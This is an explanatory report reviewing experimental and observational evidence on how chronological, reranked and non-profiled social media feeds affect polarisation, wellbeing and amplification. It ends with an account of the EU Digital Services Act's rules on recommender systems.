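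The small group also makes the main finding less precise. The margin of error for switching the algorithm on is about twice as wide as for switching it off, and the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly double it. The finding describes what happens when people who have avoided the algorithm start using it, but most users already use it.

### Does the X experiment explain the Facebook result?

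Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it does, at least in part. The Facebook and Instagram study only removed the algorithm, and removing it on X also left political attitudes unchanged, so the earlier result doesn't show that ranking had never influenced anyone. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also called the findings complementary to the Meta experiments.

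The explanation works less well for affective polarisation, the outcome that prompted much of the interest in chronological feeds. On X, switching the algorithm on did not increase affective polarisation, so the experiment offers no evidence of an earlier increase that switching the algorithm off failed to reverse. Both studies found that a few weeks or months of a different feed did not change affective polarisation.

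Ranked posts can still affect how people feel about opponents. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a study in which Twitter users reported their reactions after each post. Compared with posts from the chronological feed, posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made people feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. Such reactions may fade before the next survey or may be too small to change general attitudes that people have held for years.

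Facebook's feed also relies less than X's on posts from accounts people don't follow, so it may introduce them to fewer new political accounts. To test the mechanism on Facebook, researchers would have to give the ranked feed to people who had been avoiding it and then track whom they followed.

A chronological feed also doesn't have the same political effect everywhere. On Facebook it increased the share of political posts, but on X it reduced that share from 50.2% to 46.5% and more than doubled the share of posts from news organisations. In another country or period, the most engaging political accounts might lean left, and a ranked feed might then move people to the left instead.

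### Receiving a feed and choosing one

Both experiments assigned people a feed, because groups that chose their own feeds would have differed from the start. But an optional control affects only the people who choose it, and they may respond differently from the average participant. Someone who switches to a chronological feed to escape political arguments might also unfollow the angriest accounts, which would change the feed much more than the new order alone.

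In a 2026 American poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of people preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological and 44% algorithmic. Some of the 3,759 people who started the X experiment on the ranked feed might have left it of their own accord, but the published results don't report them separately. A future experiment could ask participants which feed they want before assigning one at random, then report the effects separately for each preference.

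Both studies also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while nearly everyone else kept the ranked feed, so creators had no reason to post differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread and gradually change what they post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that depend on the individual but are poor at detecting changes in a whole society. Researchers have used simulations to study what might happen if many people switched at once.

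Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated. Later research has examined what X's algorithm shows people, which is only the first step in the proposed mechanism. In *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, Petrova (2026) reports on a 2026 study that found X promotes posts that conflict with users' stated values, perhaps because people reply to posts they dislike. Anyone repeating the 2023 experiment would have to make sure that participants' Following feeds were chronological, which is reportedly no longer X's default.

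## Do other changes to ranking improve wellbeing or reduce hostility?

Other researchers have changed particular rules in the ranked feed rather than replacing it with a chronological one. Some of the new rankings made people slightly less hostile towards political opponents, and one made them less angry while reading. None measurably improved general wellbeing.

### Ranking by what people say they want

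In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users rated the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feeds and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed, mixed together. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the engagement-ranked posts were angrier and more hostile to the poster's political opponents. They made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, and also sadder, more anxious and slightly happier.

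Participants wanted to see posts like these only slightly more than posts from the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18 standard deviations).

The researchers then constructed a hypothetical feed based on explicit preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they didn't mind and −1 if they didn't want to see more, then kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and made readers feel less of all three. It was also less partisan and hostile.

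But almost all of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with the engagement-ranked feed.

A small change to how the rule broke ties largely solved this problem. Many posts tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had first ordered tied posts at random. When they put the less hostile post first instead, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side.

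This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the new feed. There were only twenty posts to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement, so few may have been civil posts from the other side. A platform with thousands of candidate posts could do better. X's ranking has also changed since 2023, although Bonk (2026) reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that a newer study found it still favours provocative posts.

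### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a new ranking on people's real feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feeds on X. The extension left the feeds alone for three days and then altered them for seven. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

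A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. They made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the change.

The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, where participants could still reach them by scrolling. This cut exposure to them by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. This raised exposure by 23%.

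People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees cooler (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite results. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

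The two effects were similar in size even though exposure to hostile posts changed by different amounts. Those posts fell from roughly 11% of the feed to 1% in the first experiment and rose to about 13% in the second. The added posts may have had more influence because they matched people's politics, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

Participants also answered questions in the extension about their emotions while they were scrolling. Anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 when they saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. Calm and excitement didn't change. The questions appeared just after where the extension had moved or added a post, so they probably measured the effect near its strongest.

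In a survey the day after the experiment, neither group reported feeling these emotions on social media during the past week significantly more or less often than its control group. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The later survey also used a coarser scale and relied on memory, so it could have missed a small difference. The reordering had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

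### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms and a panel of experts judged them. The organisers tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that altered all three platforms for each participant.

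About 17,000 Americans installed the extension, and the study included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Of these, 2,729 were in a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. These are the effects of each treatment in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p < 0.05:

| Treatment | What the extension did | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
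| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, scaremongering and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting abortion rights | −0.020 | −0.064* |
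| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of posts | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The researchers preregistered ten outcomes: affective polarisation, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, political knowledge, mental health, negative emotions, meaningful connections, other experiences on the platforms, and platform use. They later merged meaningful connections and other experiences into one index of user experience. Only polarisation, user experience and time on the platforms changed significantly. Even Add News, which the team designed to inform people, didn't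 measurably improve their knowledge of the news.

The polarisation index combines people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. Participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change reverses roughly two and a half years of growth.

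The evidence for even this small effect is not very strong. The 1.5-degree change has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.0 to +0.1, so it just misses statistical significance. The full index is statistically significant, but a study with this many outcomes has a fair chance of producing one such result by luck. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. An unusual control group would have shifted all five results together.

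The strongest support for the result is that Piccardi and colleagues found something similar with a different sample. The treatment most like theirs, which demoted toxic posts as well as promoting constructive ones, reduced polarisation more than promoting constructive posts alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* classes the evidence for promoting civil posts as "emergent".

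### Time on the platforms and user experience

Daily use fell by about 22 seconds (7%) on Facebook and 12 seconds (11%) on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds (11%) on X. The percentages are larger than the seconds suggest because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in their desktop browsers.

Stray and colleagues present these figures as the combined effects of all five treatments, but they may describe only the two "bridging" treatments, because the supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for those two alone. Diverse Approval, by contrast, reduced use of X by half a minute a day, and a simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only about +0.13 minutes. It is therefore safer to say that some of the rankings increased use of X than that such rankings generally do.

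The index of user experience measured whether people had recently had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. It fell significantly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting and that challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant. Add News had both the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest decline in user experience.

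The study measured mental health with five World Health Organization questions about the past two weeks, such as how often people had felt cheerful or woken up rested. The combined effect was −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to +0.03). None of the five rankings had a significant effect by itself.

### People who started using a News feed

In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky's News feed, which people choose for themselves and which shows headlines from verified news organisations, newest first. They compared more than 80,000 people who began to interact with the feed (by bookmarking it or by liking, sharing or replying to its posts) with a similar number who never did.

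To make the groups comparable, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to interact with the News feed, based on 520 characteristics from at least 30 days beforehand. These included how often the person posted, the words they used and signs of distress in their posts. They then compared users and non-users with similar estimates.

After their first contact with the feed, news users' posts contained 51% more signs of depression than those of the comparison group, 36% more signs of anxiety and 28% more signs of stress. Distress rose sharply at first, then eased over the next two months but did not disappear. Signs of loneliness were 41% lower and continued to fall.

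This matched comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because matching can only balance characteristics that researchers recorded. A layoff or an alarming election result might lead someone both to open the News feed and to write gloomier posts. Such an event would also explain the abrupt rise in distress. In a randomised trial, these events would affect both groups about equally.

The groups may also have differed in how they used Bluesky from the start. News users wrote 2.04 comments a day afterwards, compared with 0.28 in the other group. Pal and colleagues matched people on how often they posted, but they don't list comments among the characteristics they used. Since commenting on a news post was one way to enter the news group, that group would have included more people who comment often even if news had no effect on them.

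The study also didn't measure how people felt. To detect distress, it used software trained on Reddit communities about depression, anxiety and similar problems. Someone who discusses a war or a famine may use some of the same words without being depressed. Pal and colleagues caution that the design doesn't establish true causality and that the results aren't clinical assessments.

The researchers also found that each extra bookmark was associated with a much larger increase in distress than each extra comment, and suggest that passive reading is worse than taking part. But the two are hard to compare because a single bookmark can bring someone hundreds of headlines, while a comment responds to one post.

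### The effects on wellbeing side by side

For comparison, the table includes the chronological-feed trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues. "SD" stands for standard deviations, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the feed | Measure | Size of effect | Uncertainty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order (Gauthier and colleagues) | Survey index, higher is worse | +0.01 SD | Not significant | 7 weeks |
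| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | Anger while scrolling, 0–100 | −5.1 points | −7.7 to −2.4 | 7 days |
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | Sadness while scrolling, 0–100 | −3.7 points | −6.4 to −0.9 | 7 days |
| All five new rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Five wellbeing questions, higher is better | −0.003 SD | −0.04 to +0.03 | 3–4 months |
| Add News only (Stray and colleagues) | Five wellbeing questions, higher is better | −0.016 SD | −0.07 to +0.04 | About 3 months |
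| Starting to use a News feed (Pal and colleagues) | Signs of depression in posts | +0.86 SD | p < 0.001, but not randomised | 2 months |

The largest effect by far comes from the Bluesky study, the only one without random assignment. When Stray and colleagues added news to randomly chosen people's feeds, wellbeing hardly changed. The two studies measured different things, and an all-news feed is a bigger change than one with up to 15% news. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the difference on Bluesky came from who chose the News feed and what they wrote about.

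The randomised trials could have missed real effects. Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds for only a week, and harm or benefit may take longer to build up. Both browser extensions worked only on computers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, so the new rankings changed only a small part of what many of them saw. An effect too small to detect in these trials might be noticeable if the phone app changed too.

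Survey questions can also be too broad to pick up temporary effects. A feed might spoil someone's lunch break every day without affecting how rested they feel in the morning. Stray and colleagues did ask about anger, sadness and disgust inside the feed, but received only 2,297 answers. Piccardi and colleagues' participants each answered a dozen or more such questions, which made a temporary change much easier to detect.

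These rankings also relied on text, and the extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not move videos and photos without captions. According to Meta figures cited in Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), posts from friends and followed accounts take up only 7% of the time people spend on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. The trials offer little evidence about the effects of reordering videos.

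But the true effects may be small. Sleep, health, work and family probably affect wellbeing far more than the order of posts does. Hostile posts made up only about a tenth of the feed on X, even among people who saw a fair amount of politics, and removing nearly all of them lowered anger at the moment of reading by just 5 points.

The interval for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is also narrow. A gain of 0.03 standard deviations, near the interval's upper end, would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile of wellbeing. Stray and colleagues add that people usually adapt to a new ranking within about three months, so the trial was probably long enough to capture lasting effects. But the three-month estimate comes from experience with how people use platforms, and mental health may change more slowly.

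### Would people choose these rankings?

In the randomised trials, researchers chose the participants' rankings. The results therefore show how a setting could affect people who leave it on, but not how many would turn it on. The experiments with value sliders on X let people choose, but didn't measure how the resulting feed made them feel.

People might also choose something different from what the researchers tested. Piccardi and colleagues' extension demoted hostile posts from both political sides. In the Twitter audit, a feed based on people's own preferences removed attacks on their side but kept attacks on the other. A control that lets people define hostility for themselves could therefore make a feed more pleasant without making them warmer towards their opponents. Some people who found the added news unpleasant would presumably have switched it off if they could.

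At least some people want a more constructive feed. MySky, an optional feed on Bluesky, ranks posts partly by whether they seem constructive. Posts that express anger or strong disagreement can still count as constructive. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, developed MySky with the researcher Renée DiResta, based partly on that work. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. We can't tell from the number of users whether MySky makes people less hostile or mostly attracts people who were already less hostile.

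## Can optional controls reduce amplification across a whole platform?

Suppose 5% of a platform's users switch to another feed, and each then sees 40% less of some kind of content. If nothing else changes, total exposure to that content falls by 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. As this hypothetical example shows, a control can make a large difference to the people who use it but very little difference to the platform as a whole. With the same 40% reduction per person, half of all users would have to switch to cut total exposure by a fifth.

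We can express the same result as amplification. If a chronological feed has 40% less of the content than the ranked feed, the ranked feed has 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much, an amplification of 67%. After 5% of users switch to the chronological feed, average exposure across the platform is still 63% above the chronological level.

### Who switches, and how others react

The calculation assumes that the people who switch used to see an average amount of the content. More generally:

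fall in total exposure = switchers' share of all exposure × reduction for each switcher

If the users who adopt the controls used to see half the average amount, they account for only 2.5% of exposure, and total exposure falls by 1%. If they used to see twice the average, it falls by 4%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because the heaviest users in YouGov's 2026 poll were more likely to prefer an algorithmic feed.

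People may also use the platform less after switching. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed cut participants' time on the platforms by about a fifth. If switchers cut their use by the same amount, each would see 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% as much of the content as before, and total exposure would fall by 2.6%. But participants spent some of their freed-up time on TikTok and YouTube, where they may have seen similar content.

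Creators have little reason to change their posts while most of their audience uses ranked feeds. Suppose a provocative version of a post gets 30% more views than a calm one in ranked feeds, but 10% fewer in chronological feeds because some followers leave. With 5% of the audience on chronological feeds, the provocative version still gets 28% more views overall (0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 10). It loses its advantage only once 75% of the audience has switched.

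Reshares also carry the effects of ranking into chronological feeds. A person who has switched still sees what friends share, and friends find much of it in their ranked feeds. The chronological feed also still includes posts from accounts the person followed because of the algorithm. The experiments on Facebook and X already include these effects, because nearly everyone else kept the ranked feed. If most people switched, what each person sees might therefore change more than it did in the experiments.

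Some side effects of optional controls could be helpful. If 1% of a million users ask for niche content, the recommender gets click data from 10,000 people on posts that few others have seen. That data could help good but obscure posts reach everyone else. The slider experiments on film and art sites didn't measure this effect.

### A simulation of the Italian Twitter debate

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) simulates what might happen if many people switched at once. The researchers collected tweets that Italian politicians, parties and news outlets posted between 2018 and 2022, along with other users' retweets of them. They kept only accounts that were active in every month of a calendar year, which left 75 to 90 "leaders" and about 7,400 to 9,400 other users in each sample, out of 2.7 million in the full dataset.

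The model separates what people see from what they do with it. For each user and leader:

expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of them from that leader × chance of retweeting such a post

In the model, the number of posts a user sees depends on how much they retweeted the month before. Each leader's share of those posts depends on how often the leader posts and on which leaders similar users retweeted. The chance of a retweet depends on how many of that leader's posts the user has retweeted before. Six parameters control the strength of these influences, and the researchers fitted them separately for each of 55 months. In every month except March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown, the model fitted the data better than repeating the previous month's retweets.

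For the chronological feed, the researchers removed the influence of similar users. Each user saw posts only from leaders they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often each leader posted. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each month and compared the results with those for the ranked feed.

With every user on a chronological feed, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, a modest drop given that users in the data averaged somewhere between 11 and 52 a month. Retweets rose in a third of the runs. This share stayed almost the same whether 10% or 100% of users switched, which suggests that the direction depended on the month rather than on chance in the simulation.

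Users also spread their retweets more evenly among leaders, the equivalent of each user retweeting about one more leader. In every run, leaders became less divided into groups with separate audiences. Modularity, which measures this division, fell by 0.11 on average.

When a randomly chosen 10% of users switched, segregation fell in 86% of runs, compared with the 50% we would expect if switching had no effect. This is encouraging for optional controls, but the 86% figure doesn't measure how much segregation fell.

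The simulation also leaves out the main complications in the simple calculation above. Switchers are chosen at random, leaders' posts stay the same, and one user's behaviour doesn't affect another's. People also see as many posts as before and never start retweeting a new leader. The users were unusually active, too. And a less segregated audience isn't necessarily friendlier, since a chronological feed didn't reduce affective polarisation in the X experiment.

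The researchers also simulated giving everyone a different ranked feed, with less weight on how often leaders posted and more on what dissimilar users retweeted. Retweets rose by 3.8 per user, and segregation fell in 76% of runs, but the average drop was only about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed. Platforms might accept such a change more readily because it doesn't reduce engagement.

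### How time order favours frequent posters

A chronological feed has no amplification if the baseline is chronological order, but it amplifies the accounts that post most if the baseline is equal exposure for every followed account. For example, if someone follows a friend who posts once a day and a newspaper that posts twenty times a day, their feed will have twenty newspaper posts for every post from the friend.

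Ranking can weaken this advantage. In the Italian data, a leader's exposure in the ranked feed rose with the number of posts, but less than proportionally. Suppose one leader posts 90 times and another 10 times. In a chronological feed, the busier leader gets 90% of the exposure. If exposure in a ranked feed were proportional to the square root of the number of posts, that leader would get 75%.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm chronological feeds, according to The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. The article accepts that the problem is real but argues that Instagram helped create it, because the ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much. Those accounts wouldn't necessarily post less if some users turned ranking off.

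Readers may also want more posts from publishers. In the X experiment, chronological feeds contained a larger share of news and a smaller share of posts by political activists. But the incentive to post more is wasteful, because if every account posts twice as often, none gains a larger share and readers have twice as much to scroll through. A platform could limit how many posts from one account appear in a row without profiling anyone.

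A feed of followed accounts can introduce new creators to strangers only through reshares. Hutchinson reported in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (2026) that Mosseri also argued removing ranking would hurt creators who rely on Instagram to reach an audience.

### How popularity lists concentrate attention

A non-profiled feed can also rank posts by general popularity, as TikTok's For You feed does when a European user turns off personalisation. If even a few people switch to such a feed, the biggest hits can reach a much larger audience. Suppose the personalised feed shows a hit video to 2% of users. If 5% of users switch to a feed that shows everyone this video first, its audience grows to 6.9% of users (0.95 × 2% + 5%). The extra views may then raise the video's ranking in personalised feeds too.

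*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, the classic experiment on popularity lists. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults, visited an online music market. They could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

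The researchers randomly assigned about 20% of participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the researchers could observe the same competition eight times.

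In the first of two experiments, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, 7,192 people saw them in a single column. Each world's column listed the most downloaded songs first, while the independent group's column was in random order.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). Downloads were also more unequal in the second experiment's worlds than in the first's.

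Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group. Very good songs seldom failed and very bad ones seldom succeeded, but quality was a poor predictor of how the others would do.

Random assignment makes comparisons within each experiment strong, but comparisons between the two experiments are weaker because the layout changed and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. The second experiment also introduced sorting while still showing download counts, so it can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the counts.

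The independent group in Music Lab saw a random order, not a personalised one, so the experiment doesn't prove that a popularity list concentrates attention more than a profiled feed does. The news-site test described earlier is more relevant to that question, because personalisation reduced popularity bias there.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A popularity list can therefore preserve the effects of an early accident or deliberate manipulation, even though it treats every user the same.

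### How many people choose a non-profiled feed?

No platform seems to have published this number. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiled recommender. The Next Web calls European adoption "modest" but gives no figure or source. The platforms' latest risk reports and audits under the DSA came out in late 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of them. The library may help researchers check whether any platform has now disclosed the number.

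The closest public figures are for other controls. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025, according to Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*. Social Media Today put TikTok's European audience at 170 million in the first half of that year, which implies that about 1.5% had used the filters.

Chapman and Steinberg also examined company documents released in American lawsuits. Very few minors used optional safety tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls, often less than 2%. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use a break feature they had to turn on themselves. People may want a different feed more than they want a reminder to stop scrolling, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many would use feed controls.

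The X experiment suggests that uptake can be much higher, since 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began. However, the participants were regular X users, and the chronological feed was an ordinary part of the app.

If each user who switches sees 40% less of some content, total exposure falls by 0.6% when 1.5% of users switch and by nearly 10% when 24% do. The platform-wide effect therefore depends heavily on the uptake rate, which platforms could easily publish.

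Low uptake may mean that people don't know about the option or struggle to keep it on, rather than that they don't want it. After a court ruling, Meta had to make its non-profiled option easier to find and keep on in the Netherlands from January 2026. Comparing uptake there with uptake in neighbouring countries would help separate lack of interest from poor design.

### Is amplification a collective harm?

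The case against relying on optional controls resembles the case against relying on individual drivers to clean up a city's air:

1. Engagement-based ranking influences what people post and share, as well as what each user sees.
2. Some of the harm therefore reaches people who have turned the ranking off.
3. One person's decision to switch has almost no effect on that harm.
4. People mostly choose the feed that suits them, so fewer will switch than would be best for everyone.
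5. An optional control therefore can't cure the harm. A cure has to change the feed that most people receive.

Ranking plausibly influences what people post, but the experiments in which researchers changed a few thousand feeds couldn't test this. The harm to people outside the ranked feed is also uncertain. The trials of new rankings found small effects on hostility and none on general wellbeing, but their control groups used the same platform, so the trials would have missed any effect that spread across all of it.

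The argument's weakest step is its claim about motives, because a person can want a chronological feed without caring about the public. In YouGov's poll, 46% of Americans said they preferred one. If they all switched, total exposure in the example would fall by about 18%. People may not use the feed they say they prefer, but private choices could reduce amplification considerably if switching were easy and many people liked the result.

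If individual choices aren't enough, users could make decisions together. Cheng and colleagues propose a daily ballot in which users vote on temporary priorities for the feed, such as more local news. They also suggest letting communities design feeds based on shared values. Both ideas treat amplification as a shared problem without leaving the solution entirely to the company or the state. A law could also change the default.

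Defenders of optional controls can also reply that the controls have purposes besides reducing total amplification. The controls give people a say in what they read, which is valuable even if nobody else switches, and they may also protect privacy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, wrote in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should stop profiling users while the non-profiled option is on.

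Controls might also put pressure on platforms, because a company that can lose users to another feed has a reason to improve its default. Mosseri said engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people turn Instagram's ranking off. If 5% of users switched, and these users had average engagement that then halved, Instagram would lose 2.5% of its total engagement.

But a platform can also respond by making the option hard to find or limiting what it does. According to the documents Chapman and Steinberg examined, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Outside pressure may be more effective. Hutchinson reported in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (2026) that Instagram introduced an algorithm opt-out for American teenagers in December 2026 as the first part of a legal settlement by Meta.

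## What does the Digital Services Act require?

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer an alternative to profiled recommendations. They can decide how the alternative works and keep the profiled feed as the default. Separate rules on transparency and manipulative design affect how easily people can find the alternative and keep it on.

### Which companies have which duties

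Three articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) matter most for feed controls, and they don't all cover the same companies:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | Avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely (dark patterns) |
| 27 | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | Explain the main ranking criteria in the terms and conditions. If there are several ranking options, let users switch at any time, directly and easily, from the place where the ranked content appears |
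| 38 | Very large online platforms and search engines | For each recommender system, offer at least one option without profiling |

A platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and the European Commission has formally designated it. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission designated YouTube and Amazon's online store in April 2023, so both have had to offer a non-profiled option since late August 2023. A platform with 20 million EU users must explain its ranking and avoid dark patterns, but it can offer only a profiled feed.

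Summaries often confuse these duties. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) at one point attributes the non-profiled option to Article 28, which protects children. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose any options they offer users for modifying the ranking criteria and, if there are several, to make them easy to reach. A guide by the law firm Freshfields, *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), wrongly describes it as requiring platforms to offer such options.

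A very large search engine must offer a non-profiled option, but it isn't clear that it must put the switch next to the results. The published version of Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, includes search engines, although the text that Parliament and the Council prepared for signature in September 2022 left them out. Articles 25 and 27 still name only online platforms. Recital 94, part of the law's introductory explanation, calls for direct access on search engines too. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they don't create duties by themselves.

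Article 27 requires platforms to name the most significant criteria in their ranking and give reasons for their relative importance. According to Freshfields, platforms don't have to list every criterion or explain how they weight each one. On that reading, X doesn't have to publish how much a reply counts compared with a like.

### What the rules are meant to achieve

Recital 70 states that recommender systems help to amplify certain messages and spread information virally, so platforms should tell people how the ranking works and how they can influence it. The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) describes the aim of Article 38 similarly, as letting people choose, to a certain extent, what information they see. A platform can therefore comply with Article 38 even if hardly anybody uses the non-profiled option and total amplification stays the same.

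Articles 34 and 35 deal with amplification more directly. Very large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental wellbeing. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The law lists changing the recommender system as one such measure, and recital 88 mentions correcting the criteria behind recommendations. Such a change could affect people who never open their settings, but the law doesn't prescribe a specific change.

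The 2025 judgment came from Amazon's attempt to overturn its designation. Amazon argued that a non-profiled option would make it harder for customers to find products that interest them. It also said that, without profiling, it would have to promote well-known companies at the expense of small ones, which is a form of popularity bias. It submitted an economic study which found that profiling helps to sell niche products.

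The EU General Court rejected these arguments. The judges reasoned that customers who dislike the non-profiled recommendations can switch back, and that Amazon could let people search for niche products by their features. They added that large companies can sell niche products too, so profiling doesn't necessarily favour small companies. They did not find that niche products sell equally well without profiling. The court accepted that Article 38 restricts Amazon's freedom of expression by limiting how Amazon can present products to people who choose the non-profiled option, but held that consumer protection justified the restriction.

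The same court had already refused to suspend the duty while the case was under way, according to Kupiec's *Amazon’s Interim Relief to Suspend Obligations on Online Advertising Transparency* (2023). Amazon told reporters that it intended to appeal the 2025 judgment, according to SpaceDaily. The Commission won but has appealed too, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

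### What the law leaves open

The DSA doesn't require a chronological feed. The EU General Court noted that Article 38 contains no rules on how a platform presents products once it has stopped profiling. A platform could rank items by date, general popularity or an editor's choice, or show them at random.

The law also does not require a diversity slider, topic settings or a box for written instructions. China's rules go further in this respect. Reviglio and Fabbri report in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* that Chinese law requires platforms to let users select or deselect the tags that represent their inferred interests. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, also lets users set how strongly each interest counts.

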